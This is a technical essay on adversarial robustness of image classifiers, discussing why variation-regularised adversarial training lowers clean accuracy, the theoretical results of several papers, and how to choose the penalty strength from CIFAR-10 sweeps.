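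The choice of pretrained network may matter as much as the training objective. After full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets did best. After only 5 epochs, or when only the last layer was trained, the top three networks were ones that had already been adversarially trained. A test of a smoothness penalty on pretrained networks would therefore need the same starting network and the same amount of fine-tuning with and without the penalty.

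Larger images may weaken the link between source and target sets, as they do for a linear extractor with an ℓ2 source and an ℓ∞ target. The Imagenette results fit this pattern. At 224 by 224 pixels, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 had 0.00% accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 12/255 without the variation penalty and 9.53% with it. Both accuracies were higher on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images.

Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet experiment and the tests of the LipSSD object detectors went beyond small classifiers, but did not include the StAdv or ReColor attacks. Fahradyan and colleagues counted switching units in small language models, but did not train such a model with a penalty and then attack it.

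Applying the CIFAR-10 results to language models would be a much bigger step. Text consists of separate tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by 8/255. A variation penalty would need a new source set, such as small changes to token embeddings or a list of allowed word substitutions. The expansion function would have to link that set to whatever rewording an attacker might use, and we cannot estimate the strength of that link from measurements on images.

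## Finding why clean accuracy falls

In the main tests of AT-VR, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 13 points, and researchers disagree about why. Some think accuracy and robustness conflict in the data themselves, so any robust classifier must make more mistakes on clean images. Others think the drop comes from training with too few images, too small a network, or an objective that rewards the wrong behaviour. More images or a better objective could remove the drop only if it comes from training.

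### Ten points and a slope limit

Suppose a classifier computes one score and answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. Nine training points of class A sit together, and one point of class B lies 0.2 away. The score's slope may not exceed 1, so the scores at the two locations can differ by at most 0.2. The classifier can still label all ten points correctly by giving the A points a score of +0.1 and the B point a score of −0.1.

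But training minimises the loss, not the number of mistakes. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a point with margin m. Scores of +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B give a total loss of 6.44. Raising both scores together lowers the loss on the nine A points and raises it on the one B point. The total is lowest, at 3.07, when the scores are about +2.2 for A and +2.0 for B, so the classifier gets the B point wrong.

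With a loose enough limit on the slope, the model with the lowest loss classifies the class B point correctly again. With k points of class A against one of class B, this happens only if the two scores can differ by more than ln(2k − 1). For k = 9 that is 2.83, which requires a slope above 14 at this distance. For k = 99 the slope must exceed 26.

A penalty can have the same effect as a hard limit. Suppose training adds μ times the difference between the two scores to the total loss. For μ up to 0.9, minimizing the loss gives the B point a probability μ of being an A, so the classifier gets it wrong once μ passes 0.5. If there were two B points in the same place, the classifier would get them right until μ reached 1. Increasing the penalty therefore causes errors on isolated points first.

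The slope limit only partly explains the drop in clean accuracy, because a different loss can give a different result under the same limit. The hinge loss, max(0, c − m), is zero once a point's margin m reaches a target c. With c = 0.1, scores of +0.1 and −0.1 give zero loss, which is the minimum. With c = 1, the best scores are +1 and +0.8, so B is misclassified again.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) reports this in a trained network whose slope was limited to 1. Each of the two classes had 90% of its points in one cluster and 10% in another. The network treated the small clusters as noise when the temperature (the number that multiplies the scores inside the loss) was low, and fitted them when it was high.

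### Tasks in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95. Each of d weak features equals η × y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

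With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03 × y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03 × y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1.

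Their theorem covers every classifier, so more training data would not help. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ × p/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound holds because an attacker can shift the weak features of a class +1 input whose strong feature is correct, making it look exactly like a clean class −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike. Inputs with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the total and inputs with a wrong one only 5%, so each point of clean accuracy gained on the rare kind lowers robust accuracy on the common kind by 19 points.

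*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker does not produce proper adversarial examples. The numbers above support the objection, because the shifted weak features typically favour the wrong class by e^18 to 1, while a correct strong feature favours the right class by only 19 to 1. The attacker has in effect produced a typical member of the other class, whereas a cat photograph altered by 8 steps per colour value still shows a cat.

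Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example in the paper that introduced TRADES. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class alternates in stripes of width ε, which is also the attack radius. The perfect classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can change every prediction. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

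The example illustrates the split of errors behind TRADES:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the fraction of clean inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and boundary error is the fraction that it gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong. In the stripes example, the perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, while the constant classifier has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0.

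The same arithmetic applies to AT-VR. For the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced boundary error under the source attack from 35.4% to 24.1% but raised natural error from 17.2% to 27.1%, so robust error fell by only 1.4 points. Robust error is the sum of natural and boundary error for every classifier, so this calculation doesn't show that reducing boundary error required raising natural error.

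### How far apart real classes are

In both constructions, the attacker can move an input to where the other class normally lies. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, in ℓ∞ distance. The table gives the smallest distances, with colour values between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

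| Dataset | Closest test and training pair | Closest training pair | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Two images can be altered into the same picture only if they are within twice the attack radius of each other. In all four datasets the closest pair is further apart than that, and on CIFAR-10 it is more than three times that distance apart. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.

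Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both robust and accurate when the classes are separated. Suppose every pair of classes is at least 2r apart. For each class i, let f_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the smallest value.

1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, so each f_i changes by at most t/r. The function is therefore Lipschitz with constant 1/r.
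2. At a clean picture of a cat, the value for cat is 0 and every other value is at least 2.
3. After any move shorter than r, the value for cat is below 1 and every other value is above 1, so the answer is still cat.

In the ten-point example, this construction gives the scores of +0.1 and −0.1, up to a change of scale.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in these image tasks. They note that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies only when the attack radius is at least 2η, the distance between the centres of the two classes in each weak feature. In their own measurements, attacks are small compared with the distance between classes.

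This makes an unavoidable conflict unlikely for small ℓ∞ attacks on these four datasets. But the construction needs the distance to every possible cat, and a learner has only the cats in its training set. Using only those, the method becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which is much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a neural network. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that trained networks might depend on brittle features even if a perfect classifier exists. In their tests of linear classifiers on MNIST, ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while robust training did not. Adding such pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

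The other gap concerns unforeseen attacks. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only that the ℓ2 distance is at least 0.212, but two ℓ2 balls of radius 0.5 overlap unless their centres are more than 1 apart. Most pairs of photographs are much further apart than this, but the table does not prove it, and it doesn't cover warps or colour shifts. So a conflict could exist for all these attacks together even though none exists for the ℓ∞ attack.

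### What a network with a slope limit can fit

Béthune and colleagues showed that Lipschitz networks can classify as accurately as ordinary networks, which refutes the separate objection that they are too simple to be accurate. Any ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its outputs by L gives a network whose slope never exceeds 1. The new network classifies every input the same way, so it is equally robust to every attack. The slope limit restricts how steeply the score changes, but not the shape of the boundary where the score crosses zero.

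They tested this by training a network with a limit of 1 on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, and it reached 99.96% training accuracy. Another network learned a boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at every scale. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with the same limit and no residual connections or batch normalisation reached 88.2% validation accuracy once they tuned the loss.

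However, the same rescaling shows that a slope limit alone does not make a network more robust. Robustness comes from large margins under the limit, and those can conflict with accuracy. Among the most accurate classifiers, the one with the largest certificates (guaranteed safe distances) uses the signed distance to the ideal boundary as its score. Raising the average certificate further means accepting more mistakes. Béthune and colleagues proved that the classifier with the highest average certificate can have an error rate close to 50%, even when the two classes do not overlap. Very low temperatures push training towards this classifier.

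So neither the separation of the data nor the slope limit forces a robust classifier to lose accuracy on these benchmarks. That leaves open why training doesn't produce a more accurate one.

### Poor fit or poor generalisation

If training leaves rare cases misclassified, as in the ten-point example, accuracy on the clean training images should fall. If there are too few images to learn a robust rule, training accuracy can stay high while test accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues published training and test accuracy for several methods, none of which used a variation penalty. In the table, the last two columns add up to the loss of test accuracy relative to ordinary training. TRADES uses a penalty weight of 6.

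| Dataset and training | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Points lost in training accuracy | Points added to the train–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | | |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 98.93% | 84.46% | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 97.72% | 93.47% | | |
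| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 96.22% | 90.33% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES | 93.34% | 88.92% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet, gradient penalty | 91.12% | 88.51% | 6.6 | −1.6 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training barely lowers accuracy on the training images, and nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy comes from poorer generalisation. On Restricted ImageNet, by contrast, TRADES fits the training images less well than ordinary training does, but its train–test gap is almost the same. The gradient penalty lowers training accuracy on both datasets. In a blog post about this research, the machine-learning group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD ML) attributes some of these losses to underfitting and warns that beyond some point extra smoothness lowers accuracy.

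Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step and usually improves generalisation. On SVHN, with TRADES at a weight of 3, dropout cut the train–test gap on clean images from 7.5 points to 0.5. It raised clean test accuracy from 91.85% to 94.00%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Clean accuracy was still about 2.7 points below the 96.66% of an ordinary network with dropout.

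Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was 86.43%, 7.4 points below the ordinary network with dropout. But one result there is hard to reconcile with the idea that smoothness itself lowers accuracy. Dropout made the TRADES network with weight 6 smoother, reducing its measured local Lipschitz constant from 13.05 to 8.13, while its clean accuracy rose from 84.46% to 84.69% and its accuracy under PGD rose from 48.58% to 52.32%.

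The evidence is mixed on whether the poor generalisation comes from a shortage of data. When Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST if there were few images, because it acted as data augmentation. With more images the benefit disappeared, and eventually the robust networks fell behind the ordinary ones. These tests stopped at the size of the standard datasets, so the robust networks might still catch up if trained on far more images.

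### Network size and the law of robustness

A network may also be too small to be both smooth and accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result of this kind. Take n training examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters. Labels contain some noise, meaning a part that no function of the input can predict, with variance σ². If the model's mean squared error on the training set is lower than σ² by an amount t, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

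(t/σ) × √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Fitting the data at all takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays small takes roughly nd.

The argument relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that keeps a function with a small Lipschitz constant close to its average at most inputs. Suppose the labels are random, half +1 and half −1. Any fixed function with Lipschitz constant L then fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

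Bubeck and Sellke compare this with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guess that MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which would put nd between 1 and 10 million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion.

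For CIFAR-10, the law's lower bound is 1.8 times as high for a ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) as for a WRN-28-10 (about 36 million). If limited network size were the main cause of the drop in clean accuracy, the WRN-28-10 should lose less clean accuracy for the same gain in robustness. But in the 2022 tests of AT-VR with an ℓ∞ source, both networks gained about one point of union accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two tests used different penalty strengths.

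A more basic difficulty is that the law applies to models that fit noise. A model whose training error is below the noise level has partly memorised unpredictable labels, and losing that memorisation need not reduce test accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level avoids the law's conclusion. Most CIFAR-10 labels are predictable from the image, so to apply the law to such data, Bubeck and Sellke have to treat difficult images as noise.

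The constants are another obstacle. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants and requires nt² to be at least 4,096 × ln(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, t must be at least 0.69. If the labels are +1 and −1, noise of that size means more than a fifth of them are wrong. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant also contains a factor of 1/512. The theorem as proved therefore does not apply to CIFAR-10, though its scaling might still be a useful guide.

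The law links smoothness to training error, while clean and robust accuracy are measured on test images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between these quantities an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect them with a short inequality. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and clean training error E, moving each input by up to ε changes each output by at most Lε, so its robust training error is at most (√E + Lε)². Its robust test error can't be lower than the noise σ². The gap between the two is therefore at least

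σ² − (√E + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.10, E = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06 for L = 1 and at least 0.01 for L = 2. The smoother model has the larger guaranteed gap because its robust training error must be lower, while noise keeps the test error up. A wide robust train–test gap, like those Yang and colleagues found, therefore does not prove that smoothness harms generalisation.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on L, but these have little to do with clean accuracy in practice. Their general bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which drops the isoperimetry assumption. For 50,000 images with 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is nearly the same as for a single image. For models with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack radius, but still not on the number of parameters, and it covers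 squared error, not cross-entropy. They leave experiments to future work.

### Closing the loss gap from the wrong end

In 2025, Dai and colleagues linked the fall in clean accuracy to their own theory. Corollary 3.2 of their paper concerns two attacks. For each image, let A₁ and A₂ be the largest distances that the first and second attack can move the logits from their clean values. Then, with high probability,

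union loss − clean loss ≤ ρ × average of (A₁ + A₂) + D,

where the union loss uses the worse attack on each image, ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and D is the sampling error from before. (The larger of A₁ and A₂ would do in place of their sum, since only one attack applies to each image.) ALR reduces the distance for the attack used in training, and therefore the bound. Dai and colleagues say that the loss of clean accuracy under all four of their penalties aligns with this result.

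The corollary is consistent with a loss of clean accuracy but does not imply one. Suppose the clean loss is 0.3 and the union loss is 2.3, a gap of 2.0. A penalty could reduce the gap to 1.2 by changing the losses to 0.1 and 1.3, or by changing them to 0.8 and 2.0. Only the second change raises the clean loss. A higher clean loss also doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because shrinking the logits can raise the loss too.

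When a penalty discourages large differences between logits, the network can no longer give every training image a large margin. As the ten-point example shows, cross-entropy then favours larger margins for common images over correct answers for isolated ones. Together, these two ideas predict that clean training accuracy will fall. It does fall in the Restricted ImageNet results for TRADES and the gradient penalty, but not in the CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training.

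### Constant outputs as the wrong target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual robust objective is wrong even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. It trains the network to predict the label probabilities of the clean input x at every perturbed input x′, but the true probabilities at x′ may differ. A network that gave the correct probabilities everywhere would therefore not minimise this objective.

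Suppose there are only two images, equally common, and each lies in the other's perturbation set. People would label the first "cat" 90% of the time and the second "cat" 40% of the time, and otherwise "dog". Error is the difference in the probability of "cat".

| Network's probability of cat | Usual robust error | Error against the true probabilities | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 (correct) | 0.50 | 0 | 75% |
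| 0.65 and 0.65 (constant) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 65% |

The constant network still has a lower error than the correct one under the usual objective, even though the constant network now answers "cat" for an image that is more often a dog. Pang and colleagues replace the target with the true probabilities at x′ and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Under SCORE, the correct network has zero error. In a test with one input dimension and 60,000 training examples, a small network trained with SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained with the usual robust error learned a curve that was too smooth.

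They also proved how the two errors are related when the measure of difference is a true distance. Let C be the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true label probabilities within the perturbation set. Then

|usual robust error − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C.

At first, reducing the usual error lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But once the usual error is below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, and the network becomes smoother than the truth. In the two-image example, C is 0.5, and the constant network's usual error is 0.25 below that. In a similar one-dimensional test, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to about 0.12.

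The argument extends to TRADES, because Pang and colleagues proved that its error, measured with a true distance, stays within a fixed multiple of the usual robust error. It is also relevant to the variation penalty and ALR. Both are zero only when the outputs are constant within the source set, so they penalise a network for tracking a real change in the label probabilities.

How much this matters depends on C, which nobody can compute for real images without knowing the true probabilities. If the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues found, and almost every image has an obvious label, C is close to zero and the usual target is nearly right. The argument is more convincing for ambiguous images and large perturbation sets. It applies fully to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because the attack there changes the most probable label of nearly every input.

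### The smooth-boundary hypothesis

In 2022, Dai and colleagues explained AT-VR's loss of clean accuracy only briefly. They hypothesised that the penalty smooths the decision boundary, which may stop the network from fitting certain inputs well.

A small variation does not require a smooth boundary. A score can change slowly while its boundary has sharp corners, as in the snowflake network, as long as the margins near those corners are small. But AT-VR also minimises the adversarial loss, which favours large margins throughout the source set. A boundary that must stay far from every training image has less room for sharp bends, so the hypothesis is plausible for the objective as a whole.

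Their own results for perceptual training are evidence against the idea that a smoother boundary always lowers clean accuracy. With an LPIPS limit of 1, raising the variation penalty from 0 to 0.05 and then 0.1 took clean accuracy from 71.6% to 72.1% and 72.5%. With a limit of 0.5, the same increases took clean accuracy from 86.6% to 86.9% and then 85.1%, while union accuracy over four attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. Perceptual training at the larger limit may already have removed the fine detail that the penalty would otherwise have removed, since clean accuracy there was low even without the penalty.

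### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about which images the network loses and what would bring them back.

| Explanation | Where the mistakes appear | What should restore clean accuracy at the same robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | Images that an attacker can turn into another class | Nothing |
| Too few images | Mainly test images | More labelled images |
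| Network too small | Training images as well | A larger network |
| Loss favours common cases | Isolated training images near another class | A higher temperature or a different loss |
| Constant outputs are the wrong target | Ambiguous images | A target that follows the true label probabilities |

An experiment could start with artificial images whose labels are certain and whose classes are a known distance apart, well over twice the attack radius. This rules out a conflict in the data and makes Pang and colleagues' C zero. If a variation penalty still lowers clean accuracy, the cause must be the amount of data, the network or the loss. The experimenter can then vary the number of images, the width of the network and the temperature separately, running each combination several times. Afterwards, the experimenter could move the classes closer together or make some labels uncertain to measure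 how much the remaining explanations add.

The comparison has to hold smoothness fixed using a measure that does not depend on the scale of the logits, such as variation divided by the average clean margin. Otherwise a higher temperature might restore accuracy just by weakening the penalty. The comparison should also hold robust accuracy fixed, because a network that regains clean accuracy by becoming less robust has not improved the trade-off.

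On real images, measuring clean accuracy on the training set would take much less work and would already narrow down the possible causes. The main tables for AT-VR and ALR give clean accuracy only on test images. If the CIFAR-10 networks with the penalty still classify nearly all their training images correctly, the drop in clean accuracy comes mostly from poorer generalisation, as it does for plain adversarial training. If they don't, the next step is to check whether the training images they misclassify are isolated, ambiguous or neither.

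## Setting the penalty's strength and limiting the loss

The drop in clean accuracy depends heavily on the penalty strength λ. Researchers usually choose λ with a sweep, training the same network at several values and comparing the results. In 2022, Dai and colleagues did this for AT-VR on CIFAR-10, using the wide residual network WRN-28-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 8/255 as the source set. Union accuracy here covers the source attack, the larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, StAdv and ReColor. The last column gives the union accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost since the row above.

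| λ | Clean | Source attack | StAdv | Union | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.93% | 49.86% | 2.28% | 1.10% | |
| 0.1 | 84.82% | 50.42% | 5.54% | 3.42% | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 83.47% | 51.19% | 15.00% | 9.81% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 80.43% | 51.16% | 21.05% | 12.06% | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 72.73% | 49.94% | 25.33% | 14.72% | 0.3 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 increased union accuracy by 8.71 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.46 points. The last increase in λ added only 2.66 points of union accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by another 7.70. The paper's main table shows λ = 0.7, which makes the penalty seem to reduce clean accuracy more than it has to. At λ = 0.3, the network already had almost two-thirds of the gain in union accuracy with less than a fifth of the loss in clean accuracy.

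The same λ can be a light penalty for one source set and a heavy one for another. Without a penalty, the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ perturbations had a source loss of 0.93 and a variation of 4.90, so λ = 0.5 would initially add 2.45 to its objective. The ℓ2-trained network had a loss of 0.64 and a variation of 0.78, so the same λ would add only 0.39. This probably explains much of why λ = 0.5 lowered mean clean accuracy by 8.8 points with the ℓ∞ source but only 2.2 with the ℓ2 source. It makes sense to measure the loss and variation on an unpenalised network first, then sweep values of λ for which λ times the variation runs from about a tenth of the loss to two or three times the loss.

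A stronger penalty does not always increase robustness. On CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ source, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 48.97% to 46.39% and union accuracy from 3.48% to 3.07%.

### How much of a sweep is noise

The wide network's sweep and most of the other data have only one run per setting, which can be misleading when the settings are close together. For a VGG-16 with an ℓ∞ source, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 appeared to improve clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lower union accuracy by 0.6 points, the opposite of the usual effect. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues repeated each setting three times, and the table gives the means and standard deviations.

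| Source set | λ | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0 | 83.01 ± 0.29% | 2.16 ± 0.28% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.05 | 82.70 ± 0.56% | 2.61 ± 0.43% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.1 | 81.79 ± 0.29% | 3.47 ± 0.50% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.3 | 78.87 ± 0.72% | 8.53 ± 0.70% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5 | 74.24 ± 2.04% | 13.35 ± 0.83% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.29 ± 0.51% | 0.52 ± 0.25% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.25 | 87.39 ± 0.36% | 5.93 ± 0.38% |
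| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 86.07 ± 0.50% | 8.70 ± 0.50% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.75 | 84.54 ± 0.61% | 10.69 ± 0.15% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 84.71 ± 1.32% | 11.58 ± 0.37% |

An exchange rate divides one noisy difference by another, so it is less certain than either. With the ℓ∞ source, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy (standard error 1.2) and gained 4.8 points of union accuracy (standard error 0.6). That is about 1.0 point gained per point lost, but moving each difference by one standard error can put the rate anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6. For the step from 0 to 0.05, both differences are too small to give a meaningful rate. With the ℓ2 source, clean accuracy at λ = 0.75 and λ = 1 is too close to tell apart.

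If the wide network varies about as much between runs as ResNet-18, its last step is still clearly bad, because 7.7 points is over three times the likely error. The rates of 2.1 and 4.7 for its first two steps are much less reliable, so it is safer to combine those steps into one with a rate of 3.5.

### When to stop raising λ

Whether a given exchange rate is good enough depends on how often attacks happen. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, measure a network by its correct classification rate. If an attacker alters a share ρ of all inputs, this rate is

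(1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy.

In one analysis of the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, the undefended version got more answers right than the defended one when fewer than about 17% of inputs were adversarial.

The same formula gives a stopping rule for λ. Use union accuracy as the robust accuracy, and suppose that a step loses c points of clean accuracy and gains u points of union accuracy. The step helps if ρ × u is larger than (1 − ρ) × c, which means that ρ must exceed

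c / (c + u).

| Network and source | Step in λ | c | u | Worthwhile if ρ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | 0 to 0.3 | 2.46 | 8.71 | 22% |
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3.04 | 2.25 | 57% |
| WRN-28-10, ℓ∞ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 7.70 | 2.66 | 74% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0 to 0.3 | 4.14 | 6.37 | 39% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 4.63 | 4.82 | 49% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.90 | 5.41 | 14% |
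| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0.25 to 1 | 2.68 | 5.65 | 32% |

The table omits values of λ that are never the best choice. For the wide network, λ = 0.1 beats no penalty once ρ passes 32%, but by then λ = 0.3 is better than both. A trainer who raised λ step by step and stopped at the first increase that didn't help would miss λ = 0.3, so it is better to compute the correct classification rate for every λ in the sweep.

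Suppose attackers alter 30% of inputs (ρ = 30%). The wide network's overall accuracy is 60.5% without the penalty, 61.4% at λ = 0.3, 59.9% at 0.5 and 55.3% at 0.7, so the rule picks 0.3. But an ordinary WRN-28-10, which has a clean accuracy of 95.37% in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, would reach 66.8% even if it got every attacked image wrong. The penalised network overtakes it only when ρ reaches 55%. A sweep that starts from an adversarially trained network leaves out this comparison, so the final choice should always include an undefended network.

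These thresholds are high partly because the 2022 union contains stronger attacks than the 2025 one. In the 2025 tests by Dai and colleagues, ALR with λ = 1 and an ℓ2 source lowered clean accuracy by 1.74 points and raised union accuracy by 30.03 points, so it is worthwhile when ρ exceeds 5.5%. It beats the undefended network when ρ exceeds 16%.

The formula also weights every mistake equally, although, as Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge, a mistake on an attacked input may do more harm. If it does ten times as much harm, u is multiplied by ten. For the wide network, λ = 0.3 then beats no penalty when ρ exceeds 2.7%, and beats the undefended network when ρ exceeds 11%.

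Another simplification is that the attacker always has every attack on the list. Many real attackers may use only the source attack, against which the penalty adds almost nothing. Suppose 75% of inputs are clean, 20% carry the source attack and 5% carry the worst attack on the list. The wide network then does best with plain adversarial training, which gets 74.5% of inputs right, compared with 73.3% with λ = 0.3 and 71.5% without any defence. If the source attack stayed at 20%, the worst attack would have to exceed 15% of inputs before λ = 0.3 became better.

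That share also depends on how quickly the defender reacts. In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues say a defence should recover from a new attack within a set time and keep clean error below a set limit throughout. If a new kind of attack appears once a year and the defender needs 30 days to notice it and retrain, attacks are unforeseen about 8% of the time. If attackers alter 20% of inputs during those days, ρ averages only 1.6% over the year. But an attack that nobody notices stays unforeseen, which makes ρ much harder to estimate. The limit on clean error is easier to use. A limit of 18%, for example, rules out λ = 0.5 and 0.7 for the wide network whatever ρ is.

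A penalty might also discourage attacks, but the gains so far are too small to deter many attackers. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, if a failed attempt brings no extra loss, attacking is profitable when the success rate exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the reward. At λ = 0.3, the success rate against the wide network falls from 98.9% to 90.2%. That drop deters only attackers whose cost per attempt is between 90% and 99% of the reward.

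All of this depends on unbiased accuracy estimates, so the sweep should use held-out images and attacks that are absent from the final test.

### The cost depends on the source set

Perceptual adversarial training with variation regularisation (PAT-VR) uses images within a limit on LPIPS distance as its source set. LPIPS has no simple projection step like the one for an ℓp ball. The search for the furthest pair of outputs therefore maximises the distance between the logits minus an LPIPS penalty for any amount by which either image exceeds the limit. This LPIPS penalty grows about tenfold during the search. Dai and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 per setting on CIFAR-10.

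| LPIPS limit | λ | Clean | Union | StAdv | ReColor | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 38.8% | 44.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 3.7% | 9.4% | 64.6% | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 31.4% | 37.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 27.8% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 28.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 72.1% | 28.2% | 59.6% | 69.7% | 29.5% | 34.8% |
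| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 28.8% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 29.4% | 35.1% |

At a limit of 1, the penalty did not lower clean accuracy, though the baseline was already low, and it raised union accuracy by only one point. At a limit of 0.5, λ = 0.1 raised union accuracy by 22.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5, a far better ratio than any in the ℓ∞ sweep. Compared with the limit of 1 at the same λ, clean accuracy was 12.6 points higher and union accuracy only 3.9 points lower. By the stopping rule, the larger limit is worth choosing only if attackers alter more than 76% of inputs.

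There are two reasons for caution. First, accuracy under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by more than 7 points at the smaller limit, so the penalty increased one kind of robustness but reduced another. Second, nearly all the improvement came between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, where StAdv accuracy jumped from 9.4% to 44.9%. A jump that large in a single run should be replicated, preferably with longer attacks.

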